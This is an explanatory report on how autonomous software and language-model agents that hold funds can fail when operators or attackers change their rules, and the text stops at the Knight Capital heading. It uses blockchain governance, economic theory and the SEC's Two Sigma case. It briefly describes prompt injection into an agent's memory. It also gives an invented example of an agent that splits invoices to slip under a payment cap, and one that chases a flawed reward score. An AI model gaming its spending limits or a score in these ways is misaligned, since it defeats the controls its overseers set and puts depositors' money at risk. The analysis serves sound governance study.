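# Autonomous agents that hold funds: governance failures when operators can change the rules

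## How software comes to hold money, and where its rules can be changed

Some computer programs can move money and choose when to do it. Trading firms have run such programs for decades. Since 2015, when the Ethereum blockchain began to store and run programs, developers have also written software that takes deposits and pays them out without a company account. More recently, they have connected large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to brokerage accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. An "agent" is any software that chooses and carries out actions over time without a person approving each one, whether it is a fixed program or driven by a language model.

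The designer of an agent is whoever set its purpose and original rules. The operator runs it day to day, can alter some of its rules, and may also be its designer. A depositor is a person or fund whose money the agent handles. A rule change is any alteration of what governs the agent's actions, from a single number to the whole program. Change authority is the practical power to make a rule change, whether or not anyone meant the holder to have it, so a thief with a stolen administrator password has change authority. Drift is a growing gap between what the agent does and what its designer intended. It often follows a rule change, but it can also happen without one, when markets move away from the conditions the designer had in mind.

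Language-model agents still hold modest sums. The US broker Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 opened accounts for agentic trading in July 2026, with more than $100 million in custody. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites these figures but cautions that not all the opened accounts are necessarily active. The label "AI agent" is even harder to interpret on blockchains. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten prominent investment projects from a field whose tokens had reached a combined value above $3 billion. Only three actively traded with pooled money, while five gave advice or simulated trades and two moved deposits among passive strategies. Even where a project published its wallet addresses, the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started a given trade, because the blockchain records only what the account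 did.

### Keys, contracts and the machinery around them

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, each checking every transaction against the same rules. An ordinary account on it has a private key, a secret number that authorises payments. Whoever can use the key controls the money, so Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares it to a bearer asset. The issuer of an ordinary password can limit or cancel it, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can cancel or reverse a blockchain payment once it is final.

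A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its own rules. Ethereum's guide *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine and stresses that no user controls it. But the guide's example, a cupcake vending machine, records the address of the person who installed it as "owner" and accepts refills only from that address. Many contracts that hold real deposits also give an owner special powers, which can be much broader than the power to refill a machine.

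To avoid leaving such powers with one person, developers often use a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders approve. Three of five and four of seven are common arrangements. A four-of-seven multisig still works if three keys are lost, and a thief needs four keys to take it over. A timelock delays approved rule changes for a set period before they take effect, which gives depositors time to withdraw if they dislike a change.

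A smart contract can read only data already on its blockchain, so it relies on a service called an oracle for outside data, such as prices. Often several computers fetch each figure independently and combine their answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic consortium IC3 (the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts), points out that an oracle can guarantee which website a figure came from, but not that the figure is correct.

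Some operators run their agents inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor. The chip maker designs it so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The TEE can issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running. TEEs protect against hostile software better than against someone with physical access to the machine. According to Allen and colleagues, the current server versions gave up some resistance to physical attack for more speed and memory. A depositor who relies on a TEE therefore also relies on the chip maker and the data centre. The attestation is also of little use to someone who does not know what the identified program does, which is a problem when the operator keeps the code secret.

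### Three kinds of agent

A trading model at an investment firm turns market data into forecasts, and forecasts into orders to buy or sell. It usually needs no private key, because the money and securities sit in accounts at a broker or custodian bank, in the name of the firm or its clients' funds, and the model sends orders over the firm's own connection. The firm pays for the computers. Its staff can switch the model off or cut the connection, and the broker or exchange can refuse the model's orders. Most of the people who can stop or alter the model are employees.

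A lending protocol, meaning a set of smart contracts that together offer a lending service, is a typical example of software with automated settings. It pools deposits, lends them to borrowers who leave collateral, and raises the interest rate by a formula as the pool empties. The money is held at a contract's own address, which has no private key. The network's computers run the contract's code whenever a user's transaction calls it, and the user pays them a fee, called "gas", for the work. No one rents a server that could be shut down, so people can stop the contract only if its code provides a way, such as a pause function or a means of replacing the code.

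Whoever controls that function has great power over depositors. On Solana, another blockchain, each replaceable program has an "upgrade authority". The security firm Neodyme warns that this authority could replace an exchange with a program that does nothing but pay all deposits to the authority's own wallet. The upgrade authority may be a single ordinary key, a multisig, or a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold.

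A language-model agent with a wallet runs in a loop. In ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose design Yu and colleagues describe, some components add wallet balances, prices and earlier conversation to the text the model receives. The model picks from a list of actions, such as swapping one token for another. Other components then update the agent's stored memory, and the loop repeats with the updated memory.

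The software must be able to use a private key to pay anyone. This is fairly simple on a user's own laptop, but large models mostly run on remote servers, and whoever controls the server might take the key. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, suggests putting both key and agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or splitting the key among several machines that must agree before they can sign. The key can also stay on the user's device, which signs only after checking a mathematical proof that the right program produced the transaction. One participant prefers a cloud company's key service, which signs on request and never gives the agent the key.

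The operator of such an agent pays for the server and often for each call to the model. The operator, the server's owner and the company that supplies the model can each stop the agent from running, but stopping it does not recover the money, because moving the money requires the key. If the wallet holds the dollar-pegged tokens USDC or USDT, their issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze those tokens.

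Many products give a model less power than this. Algithami distinguishes agents that only read the blockchain, agents that draft transactions for a person to sign, agents that act within limits a user has granted, agents that sign with their own key, and groups of agents that work together. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects this safeguard to disappear, and people to approve a single instruction under which the agent makes many purchases. Anyone who can change the instruction will then be able to influence all of those purchases.

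### Intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy

Allen and colleagues argue that having a wallet does not make an agent autonomous, though companies that sell wallets for agents often claim it does because the agent can then earn, spend and survive on its own. They trace the confusion to two meanings of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules written in advance. Execution autonomy is the degree to which an agent keeps running even if people want to stop or alter it.

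A wallet lets a model make payments without a person approving each one, but it does not make the model more capable or prevent an administrator from shutting down the server. Conventional banks and card networks can also automate payments this way. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that blockchains have one advantage, because they treat a program's payment like a person's and make it hard for anyone to block.

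Software can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A language-model agent on a rented server may plan and improvise, yet its operator can shut it down in a minute. A lending contract with no owner follows a simple formula, and nobody can stop it. Adding an upgrade key removes most of that contract's execution autonomy, although it still runs on the same network of computers. *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019), by the auditing firm Consensys Diligence, presents a contract whose owner can swap the code behind it and asks whether the reader would invest. The firm hoped the answer would be no. Reading the current code does not tell an investor what the contract will do after the next swap.

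Who can change the rules matters more to a depositor than where the servers are, and the answer can differ from one rule to the next.

### Where the rules live

In an invented example, a charity keeps a reserve of $5 million in dollar-pegged tokens and entrusts it to a treasury agent. A language model chooses how much to lend through two protocols and which invoices to pay. The money sits in a smart-contract wallet, which enforces certain limits whatever the model chooses. Five trustees each hold a key, and any three of them together can change the wallet's settings. A contractor operates the server that runs the model's software.

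| Place | Rule in the example | Who can change it | A possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The wallet's program, which can lend and pay | Three trustees | A new version can also borrow |
| Parameters | A cap of $10,000 on any one payment | Three trustees | The trustees raise the cap to $100,000 |
| Instructions | A text telling the model to put safety before yield | The contractor | The contractor deletes the word "safety" |
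| Memory files | Saved notes, including suppliers' wallet addresses | The agent and the contractor | The agent saves a new address for a supplier |
| Permissions | A list of the two protocols the wallet may use | Three trustees | The trustees add a third protocol |
| Set of approvers | Five trustees, of whom three must sign | Three trustees | Two trustees leave, and the rest lower the threshold to two |
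| Rewards | A monthly score by which the software ranks its lending strategies | The contractor | The score counts interest and ignores losses |

A parameter is a number or setting that a program reads and that can be changed without rewriting the program. Code is harder to change, because nobody can edit a program once it is on Ethereum. The guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains the usual workaround. Users send requests to a proxy, a contract that holds the money and the records but not the working rules. For each request, the proxy looks up the address of another contract and runs that contract's code as if it were its own, with full power over the proxy's balance. The key holders upgrade the code by writing a new address into the proxy. Depositors keep using the same proxy address, so they may not notice the change.

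Most of the rules in the table are not code, so a check of the code can miss a change to them. For example, an attestation identifies the program inside a TEE, but does not by itself verify a number, an instruction or a note that the program loads afterwards.

Memory is the least stable of these places because the agent rewrites it as it runs. It is also open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text for a language model to read and treat as an instruction. Once the agent has saved it, that text can affect payments long after the original message is gone. A TEE helps only partly. Allen and colleagues note that a trusted source, such as a large social media site, can still carry text planted by a stranger. A TEE's operator may also be able to interrupt it and restart it from an earlier checkpoint, which erases everything the agent has stored since.

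The exchange Coinbase has added permission settings that give users more control over how their agents trade, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability, or what it can technically do, from its authority, or what it is allowed to do. It proposes that anyone dealing with an agent should first learn who operates it, which wallet it can use, what limits apply, and who can pause it or revoke its powers. Outsiders often cannot find this out. An ElizaOS agent, for example, can trade only if its operator has added a trading plugin from a registry of more than 90 plugins, and Yu and colleagues found that the public cannot audit which plugins a given agent uses.

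Some changes affect much more than others. If the trustees raise the payment cap, that affects only payments. If three new trustees replace three old ones, the new trustees can change the cap, the list of protocols and the wallet's code. The contractor cannot change any of these, but can still have the model move most of the reserve into the riskier of the two permitted protocols by rewriting its instructions, without any trustee's signature.

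### How a rule change goes wrong

An authorised change misfires when the people entitled to make it get a result they did not want. Suppose the charity's trustees vote to raise the cap to $100,000. The wallet records amounts in millionths of a dollar, but the trustees' software uses units a trillion times smaller, so the new cap is a trillion times too high and limits nothing. An authorised change also misfired in 2012, when the US broker Knight Capital released faulty software.

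Sometimes an insider makes a change that nobody approved. For example, a contractor who has a password for maintaining the server might use it to rewrite the agent's instructions to favour yield. Nothing technical prevents this, because the same password gives access to both the server and the instructions.

An outsider can instead gain the power to change the rules. They might steal three trustees' keys or, where a DAO governs, buy enough tokens to win a vote. Planting text that the model follows has a similar effect on an agent's instructions. Such a change can look legitimate afterwards because the wallet received the three valid signatures it required.

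Updates can also remove a protection by accident. The programmers of the charity's new wallet contract add borrowing, as the trustees asked, but forget to carry over the check on the list of permitted protocols. Everything works at release, but the loss may come months later, when the model first tries a protocol that the old version would have blocked.

Finally, the agent may rewrite its own guidance. After the wallet rejects an invoice for $14,000, the agent saves a note that it should split large invoices into parts below $10,000. Each later payment stays under the cap, but the cap no longer limits spending as the trustees intended.

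One loss can involve more than one of these failures, as when a thief uses stolen keys to install a version of the code without the old checks. Separating them is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, requiring signatures from more trustees hinders the thief but does not correct a mistake about units that all the trustees share.

The opposite failure occurs when people need to make a change and cannot. If three of the charity's five trustees lose their keys, nobody can ever adjust the wallet again, however badly it behaves. A contract with no upgrade function has this problem from the start. *Upgrading smart contracts* acknowledges that fixed code can prevent developers from repairing a flaw they have found. A timelock causes a milder version of the problem. A seven-day delay on changes to the charity's wallet would give the trustees time to notice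 and resist a malicious upgrade, but it would also give a thief who has found a bug a week to exploit it before the repair takes effect.

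## Theory: why the power to change the rules both repairs and endangers

The charity in the earlier example could remove every upgrade function and adjustable setting from its wallet, so that no thief could use them to change the wallet's rules. But people who write contracts usually leave someone the power to decide some things later, and economists have studied the reasons for this and its drawbacks.

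### No rulebook covers every case

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the high cost of writing a contract that covers every possible event. They separate specific rights, which the contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning something as holding the residual rights over it. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then wants another print run not covered by the contract. The printer decides whether to do it, because the printer owns the press.

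When an unforeseen event occurs, the two sides can bargain, but the owner has the stronger position, and people foresee this before they commit. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that builds beside a coal mine under a long-term contract that does not define pure coal. Ten years later, the mine can deliver coal with a high ash content, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and demand a high price for anything better. A plant owner who expects this may build further away or buy the mine first. But buying the mine gives its manager less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can take the gains. If a contract cannot specify each side's effort, control should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more.

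Grossman and Hart add that an owner cannot make a binding promise to intervene only when it helps. The promise would have to list the right occasions in advance, but residual rights cover the occasions that nobody could list. An unrestricted upgrade key presents the same problem, because the power to repair unforeseen faults also allows unforeseen harm.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this reasoning to reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's actions. They call faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" because designers cannot think of every situation, more design work costs money, and nobody yet knows how to express some goals in a form a machine can learn. In their example, a robot that earns its reward for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase that appears in its path. A human mover would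 walk around the vase even if the contract did not mention it, because law, custom and fear of a bad reputation supply the missing term.

The rules for software that holds money have such gaps too. The charity's rules might require its reserve to be kept in one dollar-pegged token, and that token might fall to 90 cents. A language model may have learned enough about prudence to question the rule, but a fixed program will follow it, so someone needs the power to step in.

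The rest of the theory applies less well to agents that hold funds. Grossman and Hart assume two managers who know the same facts and can renegotiate at no cost, whereas thousands of depositors cannot quickly bargain with an operator and usually know less than the operator does. The weaker party in their model loses part of a future gain and so invests less, while a depositor can lose the whole deposit. Grossman and Hart mention only in passing that somebody might take an owner's rights by force, which is one of the main dangers with a blockchain wallet.

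It can also be hard to tell who holds the residual rights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to carry it out. The charity's trustees have formal authority over upgrades. If none of them can read code and they sign whatever the contractor recommends, the contractor has much of the real authority despite holding no keys.

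Control can also shift depending on performance. Hart cites research on venture capital contracts in which investors gain control if a company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and founders keep more control if the company does well. A smart contract could similarly transfer control to depositors after a large loss, provided its oracle reports the loss correctly.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the whole theory by showing that fully rational parties could write a procedure of claims, challenges and fines that makes each side tell the truth, so neither would need ownership as protection. Hart knows of no real contract that does this, and concludes that people are not fully rational. Software could collect the fines automatically, but depositors would still have to understand the procedure.

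### Promises that can be revised later

Someone who can fill gaps in the rules can usually also break them. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this power causes harm even if the person who holds it is competent and wants what everyone else wants. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this result was surprising, whereas complaints about a greedy ruler are easy to understand.

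Their argument requires only that people act today on what they expect the policymaker to do later, and that the policymaker can choose again after they have acted. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when announced but not when the time comes to carry it out.

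The mathematics for two periods is short. Let S be the benefit to society, π₁ and π₂ the policies in each period, and x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, where x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so the policymaker chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance has a further term on the left-hand side:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

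This term is the value of how the expected later policy affects people's first decisions. A policymaker who chooses again later leaves it out, because those decisions can no longer change. The two choices agree only if the term is zero, which happens when people do not react to the policy they expect or when their reaction does not matter.

Suppose an operator promises a yearly fee of 1% but can change it, and depositors must leave their money in for a year. If they believe the promise and deposit $100 million, the operator earns $1 million by keeping it and $3 million by raising the fee to 3%. If they expect the increase and deposit only $20 million, the operator earns $600,000, less than the $1 million it would have earned if it could not raise the fee. Kydland and Prescott make the same point about constitutions. Workers who control a government may gain from a constitution that stops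 them seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save more when they feel safe.

A well-meaning operator faces the problem too. Suppose a lending pool promises withdrawals at any time, but its operator would halt them during a panic to protect depositors as a group. Depositors who expect a halt will rush to withdraw at the first rumour, which makes a panic more likely.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommend a slow process for changing the rules "in all but emergency situations", and suggest that new monetary and fiscal policy rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them. This is a timelock with an emergency exception, although they do not say who should declare the emergency.

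In one respect the argument applies better to software than to governments. Kydland and Prescott blame the problem on the lack of any mechanism to make future policymakers consider how their choices affect people's decisions today. A smart contract that nobody can change solves this by removing the later choice. Depositors can also often leave more easily than citizens, so advance notice of a change gives them some protection even without a vote.

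But the argument assumes that people have some idea of what the operator will do. A depositor who has never heard of the upgrade key will not discount the operator's promise, and will deposit too much rather than too little. The theory also does not cover theft, in which an operator who intends to keep a promise loses control of the key.

### What happens when the reward changes

Even an honest operator can do damage by changing what an agent tries to maximise. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the pattern may be real but depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected, and that using it for control can change how people behave.

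Suppose the charity's contractor starts scoring lending strategies by interest alone, ignoring losses. The safe strategy pays 4% a year on the $5 million reserve, or $200,000. Another pays 12% in advance, or $600,000, but has a 10% chance each year of losing the whole reserve. Its expected loss is $500,000, which leaves an expected gain of $100,000. The agent switches to it because the score triples, even though the expected gain halves. In nine years out of ten, the charity would see higher interest and no loss.

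*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart. All four could affect this score:

- Regressional: some strategies score well by luck, so the best score overstates the true gain.
- Extremal: a search for very high interest leads to unusual loans, where the usual link between interest and profit no longer holds.
- Causal: the agent raises the score without helping the charity, for example by timing loans so that interest arrives before the monthly count.
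- Adversarial: borrowers who learn how the score works offer high rates that they do not intend to pay.

The damage from selecting for high scores on a measure depends on the size of its largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as one selects for higher scores. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, about three quarters of a very high score reflects the true goal. The outcome can reverse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In one case they constructed, where large errors tend to occur when the true value is low, selecting for higher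 scores drove the goal towards its minimum. That assumption is plausible in lending, where very high interest often signals a borrower in trouble.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a remedy from the economics of pay. If an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a weaker reward may work better. A school that paid teachers by test scores would get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, which it cannot easily measure. For the charity, this might mean giving no bonus for extra interest unless the score also counts risk.

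Outsiders also respond to a measure. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model people who incur a cost to alter the data that a prediction rule uses. They propose choosing the rule by how it performs after people have responded to it. This complicates Kydland and Prescott's advice, because a simple public rule makes it easy to catch an operator who breaks it, but also lets borrowers see exactly what to manipulate.

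Goodhart's law applies only where something searches for high scores. A fixed interest-rate formula does not search, so changing one of its parameters will not make it look for loopholes, though its users may look for them. A measure can also stop working without being changed, because people have learned to exploit it, and freezing the rules would then preserve the fault.

### How long a delay should last

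A timelock slows down thieves and repairers alike. A simple calculation shows the trade-off, with numbers that are assumptions chosen for illustration.

An agent holds V = $100 million. Each year there is a chance c = 2% that a thief captures the change authority and orders the agent to pay out everything. There is also a chance b = 5% of a fault that costs r = $0.5 million an hour until someone repairs it. Every rule change must wait d hours. Depositors who notice a malicious change withdraw a share x(d) of the money during the wait: none with no delay, 60% within 24 hours and 80% within 72 hours. The expected yearly loss is

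cV(1 − x(d)) + b · min(V, rd).

The first part is the loss to thieves, and the second is the loss from faults, which cannot exceed the money in the agent. With a 24-hour delay, a thief gets the remaining 40% of the money, so the loss to thieves is 2% of $40 million, or $0.8 million. A fault costs $12 million before the repair takes effect, so the loss from faults is 5% of that, or $0.6 million.

| Arrangement | Expected loss to thieves | Expected loss from faults | Total per year |
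|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $2.0m | $0 | $2.0m |
| 24-hour delay | $0.8m | $0.6m | $1.4m |
| 72-hour delay | $0.4m | $1.8m | $2.2m |
| Nobody can change the rules | $0 | $5.0m | $5.0m |

In the last case nobody can change the rules, so a thief cannot seize that power, but a fault runs for 200 hours until the money is gone. The first row assumes an instant repair. If programmers need 12 hours to write the repair, each of the first three totals rises by $0.3 million and their order stays the same.

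Different assumptions change the ranking. If the yearly chance of capture is below 1%, having no delay beats the 24-hour delay, and if it is above 6%, the 72-hour delay is the best of the three. Unchangeable rules beat the 24-hour delay only if the yearly chance of a fault is below about 0.9%. A chance that low may be realistic for a short program that has held large sums for years, but probably not for one released last month.

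### A fast pause and a slow change

The calculation above assumes that only a rule change can stop a fault. Suppose a separate group of guardians can stop the agent from lending or paying within half an hour, but cannot change its rules or block withdrawals. A fault then costs $0.25 million before the pause, or $12,500 a year on average. With a 72-hour delay on rule changes, the expected yearly loss falls to about $0.41 million. The longer delay is now better, because the guardians can stop the fault before the rule change takes effect.

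Elem and Talmon (2026) report in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* that, in a set of 52 blockchain emergencies, small groups of key holders took roughly half an hour to respond, appointed councils took about 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. In the example, a 90-minute pause would cost only $25,000 a year more than a 30-minute one, so the charity could afford to give the power to a more careful council. However, Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, and thefts sometimes go unnoticed for much longer. The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, went undetected for six days.

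Elem and Talmon use a related formula to compare emergency powers:

expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption).

The sum runs over the possible kinds of emergency. The standing cost is the value a project loses because users distrust the power, even if nobody ever uses it. It resembles the discount that Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts. Elem and Talmon adjust it by the mood of online discussions, a rough guide, and advise treating such costs as aids to thinking because designers cannot observe them directly. Disruption is the harm a pause does to people the emergency had not affected. If each pause cost depositors $1 million and the guardians paused once every five years, including false alarms, the total in the example would rise from $0.41 million to $0.61 million. One pause a year would cancel the advantage over a plain 24-hour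 delay.

The guardians can also abuse the pause or lose control of it. If the pause blocks withdrawals, a thief who holds both powers can lock depositors in until the delay ends, which brings the expected loss from theft back to $2.0 million. If the pause leaves withdrawals open, the guardians cannot use it to stop a fault in the withdrawal code. Even honest guardians may keep a pause in force too long. Elem and Talmon compare this to national emergencies, such as Israel's, which successive governments have renewed since 1948.

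The delay itself protects only depositors who watch for changes and can leave. If 30% rather than 60% of the money leaves within 24 hours, the plain 24-hour delay costs $2.0 million a year, the same as no delay. In a lending pool, borrowers may hold most of the money. If only 20% is available to withdraw, the 24-hour delay costs $2.2 million a year, no matter how closely depositors watch. The formula leaves out anyone who could reduce the loss by cancelling a malicious change during the wait.

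The model also treats capture and faults as separate events, though a single bug can give an attacker the power to change the rules, and a market crash can reveal a fault just when many depositors want to leave. It assumes that faults drain money steadily, but some attacks take everything in one transaction, before anyone can pause. If every fault were like that, unchangeable rules would cost $5.0 million a year, and rules that can be changed after a 72-hour delay would cost $5.4 million, with or without a pause. The changeable rules would cost more because repairs would always come too late, while a thief could still capture the power to make them.

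An average doesn't show how unevenly losses fall. Elem and Talmon found that fewer than 50 of the 601 attacks they considered open to intervention caused about 80% of the losses. An operator with many separate pools may find an expected loss of $1.4 million a year tolerable, but a charity with one reserve and the same expected loss could go many years without losing anything and then suffer a loss that forces it to close.

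## Enforcement orders: Two Sigma and Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has investigated two costly failures that followed changes to automated trading software. At Two Sigma, an investment firm in New York, one employee altered settings over 21 months. At the broker Knight Capital, a technician missed one server during an update, and the software then traded out of control for 45 minutes. The SEC can compel firms to hand over records, so its orders contain details that companies rarely publish. But both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested those findings.

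### Locked code and open settings

Two Sigma manages more than $60 billion. Its models are long programs that predict prices from data, and the predictions determine what the firm buys and sells for clients. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* summarises the SEC's order of early 2025. The firm kept the code of its live models in a store called the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. As the models came to need more parameters, researchers began storing these in a separate database called celFS. Researchers and various other staff could change its contents without approval.

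The lock on the Jar protected less than it seemed to, because an edit to the database could double a model's forecast or reduce it to zero.

Employees warned senior managers about this in early 2019. Several people, including one of the firm's two founders, proposed remedies but could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this". That June an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff reversed the mistake before the market opened. The firm then restricted editing to certain engineers and required everyone else to submit a written request, or ticket.

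By then, one modeller had been changing parameters for about seven months. The SEC found that between November 2021 and August 2023 he altered the "decorrelation" parameters of 14 live models, many of which he had built or helped to build.

### How a copied forecast can look original

A firm gains little from a new model that repeats an old one's predictions. It can even lose, because it may mistake one idea for two independent pieces of evidence and bet twice as much on it. Decorrelation reduces this risk by removing the part of a model's forecast that other models already provide.

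Suppose an existing model predicts that share X will rise by 2.0% and share Y will fall by 1.0%. A new model, mostly a copy, predicts a rise of 2.1% and a fall of 0.9%. A parameter d sets how much of the existing forecast the software subtracts from the new one:

adjusted forecast = new forecast − d × existing forecast.

The firm adds the adjusted forecast to the existing one. For each percentage point of the combined forecast, it buys $1 million of a share it expects to rise, or bets the same amount against a share it expects to fall. X then rises by 2% and Y falls by 1%, so the existing model's forecasts earn $50,000.

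| Setting of d | Adjusted forecast (X, Y) | Combined forecast (X, Y) | Profit credited to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full decorrelation) | +0.1%, +0.1% | +2.1%, −0.9% | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | +1.1%, −0.4% | +3.1%, −1.4% | $26,000 |
| 0 (no decorrelation) | +2.1%, −0.9% | +4.1%, −1.9% | $51,000 |

The new model adds almost no information to the existing one. It earns almost nothing when d is 1 and $51,000 when d is 0, though its forecasts are no better. A manager who believes d is still 1 will assume that the software has removed any overlap, and will attribute the $51,000 to new information in the model.

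The firm has also nearly doubled its bets without deciding to. If both prices had moved the other way, the new model would have added a loss of $51,000 instead of $1,000. A real firm compares many models across thousands of securities, but one altered number can have the same kind of effect there.

### Pay and unexamined tickets

The SEC found that the changes at Two Sigma caused some client funds and accounts to earn over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others $165 million less. These are estimates, because they depend on what unaltered models would have earned. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) reported the firm's own earlier figures as $450 million and $170 million. Two Sigma's executives and employees were invested in some of the funds that gained, while clients bore most of the losses.

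Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC also said the firm had broken its whistleblower protection rule by asking departing employees to state that they had not complained to any government agency, so the $90 million does not reflect the parameter changes alone.

Two Sigma told clients that the researcher had acted to raise his own pay. Jian Wu, the researcher whom Zuckerman and Chung had named, said in a court filing that the firm paid him $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23 million for 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*.

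If a firm pays modellers for the original profit their models seem to make, a modeller who can edit the decorrelation setting can raise his own score. An independent reviewer could prevent this by asking why a model needs less decorrelation. The ticket system introduced in June 2022 could have provided such a review, but the SEC found that the modeller submitted some of his changes as tickets knowing that they "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". Engineers could formally refuse a change, but in practice the modeller still decided. The tickets may have made his changes look more legitimate, since each one recorded a proper request.

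The June 2022 restriction was a response to an accident, and it made accidents less likely. It did little about a researcher who asked for a harmful setting on purpose, or about altered settings already in the database.

The gains also helped to hide the problem. The changes raised returns by more than $235 million across all the affected funds, so a check for firm-wide losses alone might never have detected them. Zuckerman and Chung report that executives learned of the changes in the summer of 2023 because some models' forecasts were more alike than expected. That August the firm began to monitor the database and identified the edits.

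### The charges against Jian Wu and his defence

The SEC's order applies only to Two Sigma's two companies. Wu was not a party to it, so he had no chance in that proceeding to contest its statements about what the modeller did or knew.

The government brought its own cases against Wu on 11 September 2025. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the civil complaint, which alleges that Wu told Two Sigma his models made unique forecasts, when his undisclosed changes had in effect made them replicate other models' forecasts. The SEC wants to make him give up his gains and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working with investment advisers.

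Federal prosecutors charged Wu with one count each of securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that the firm approved and released Wu's models before he secretly changed their parameters. It also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and that, after the firm discovered his changes, he made more to hide them. If the testing allegation is true, closer control of live parameters would have addressed only part of the problem, because the misleading tests came before release.

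In December 2023, Wu asked a New York court to make Two Sigma name the people who had talked about him to investors and journalists. He planned to bring defamation claims, which the firm called frivolous. According to Bloomberg, Wu said that researchers often changed live models to fix technical problems, update data or improve efficiency. He called doing so without approval a "regular and common practice" and said that no formal policy forbade it. He also said that a separate group decided whether to use his models and how much weight to give them. He blamed the firm's weak controls on a feud between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. His petition ended in March 2024.

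The order against Two Sigma supports some of this. The SEC faulted the firm for failing to adopt written policies and supervise its employees, and many people could edit the database. One person close to the matter also told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had adjusted only the models' calibration, a more routine kind of change. Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative trading with no knowledge of the case, said in effect that the distinction should not matter, since well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

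Wu's argument about common practice is weaker for the period after June 2022, when the firm required tickets. It also applies only to the claim that he acted without permission. If he passed off copied forecasts as original, as the government alleges, then the group that set the weights was relying on false information, regardless of what other researchers were doing. The government still has to prove that he meant to deceive. Some people familiar with the events told Zuckerman and Chung that he was trying to improve the firm's performance, which would also have helped his career and pay.

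Prosecutors called Wu a fugitive when they announced the charges. Later that month, the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reported that his whereabouts were unknown and that the government was seeking to seize his Manhattan apartment. As of December 2026, no arrest, plea or judgment appears to have been reported, and the charges remain unproven.

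### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

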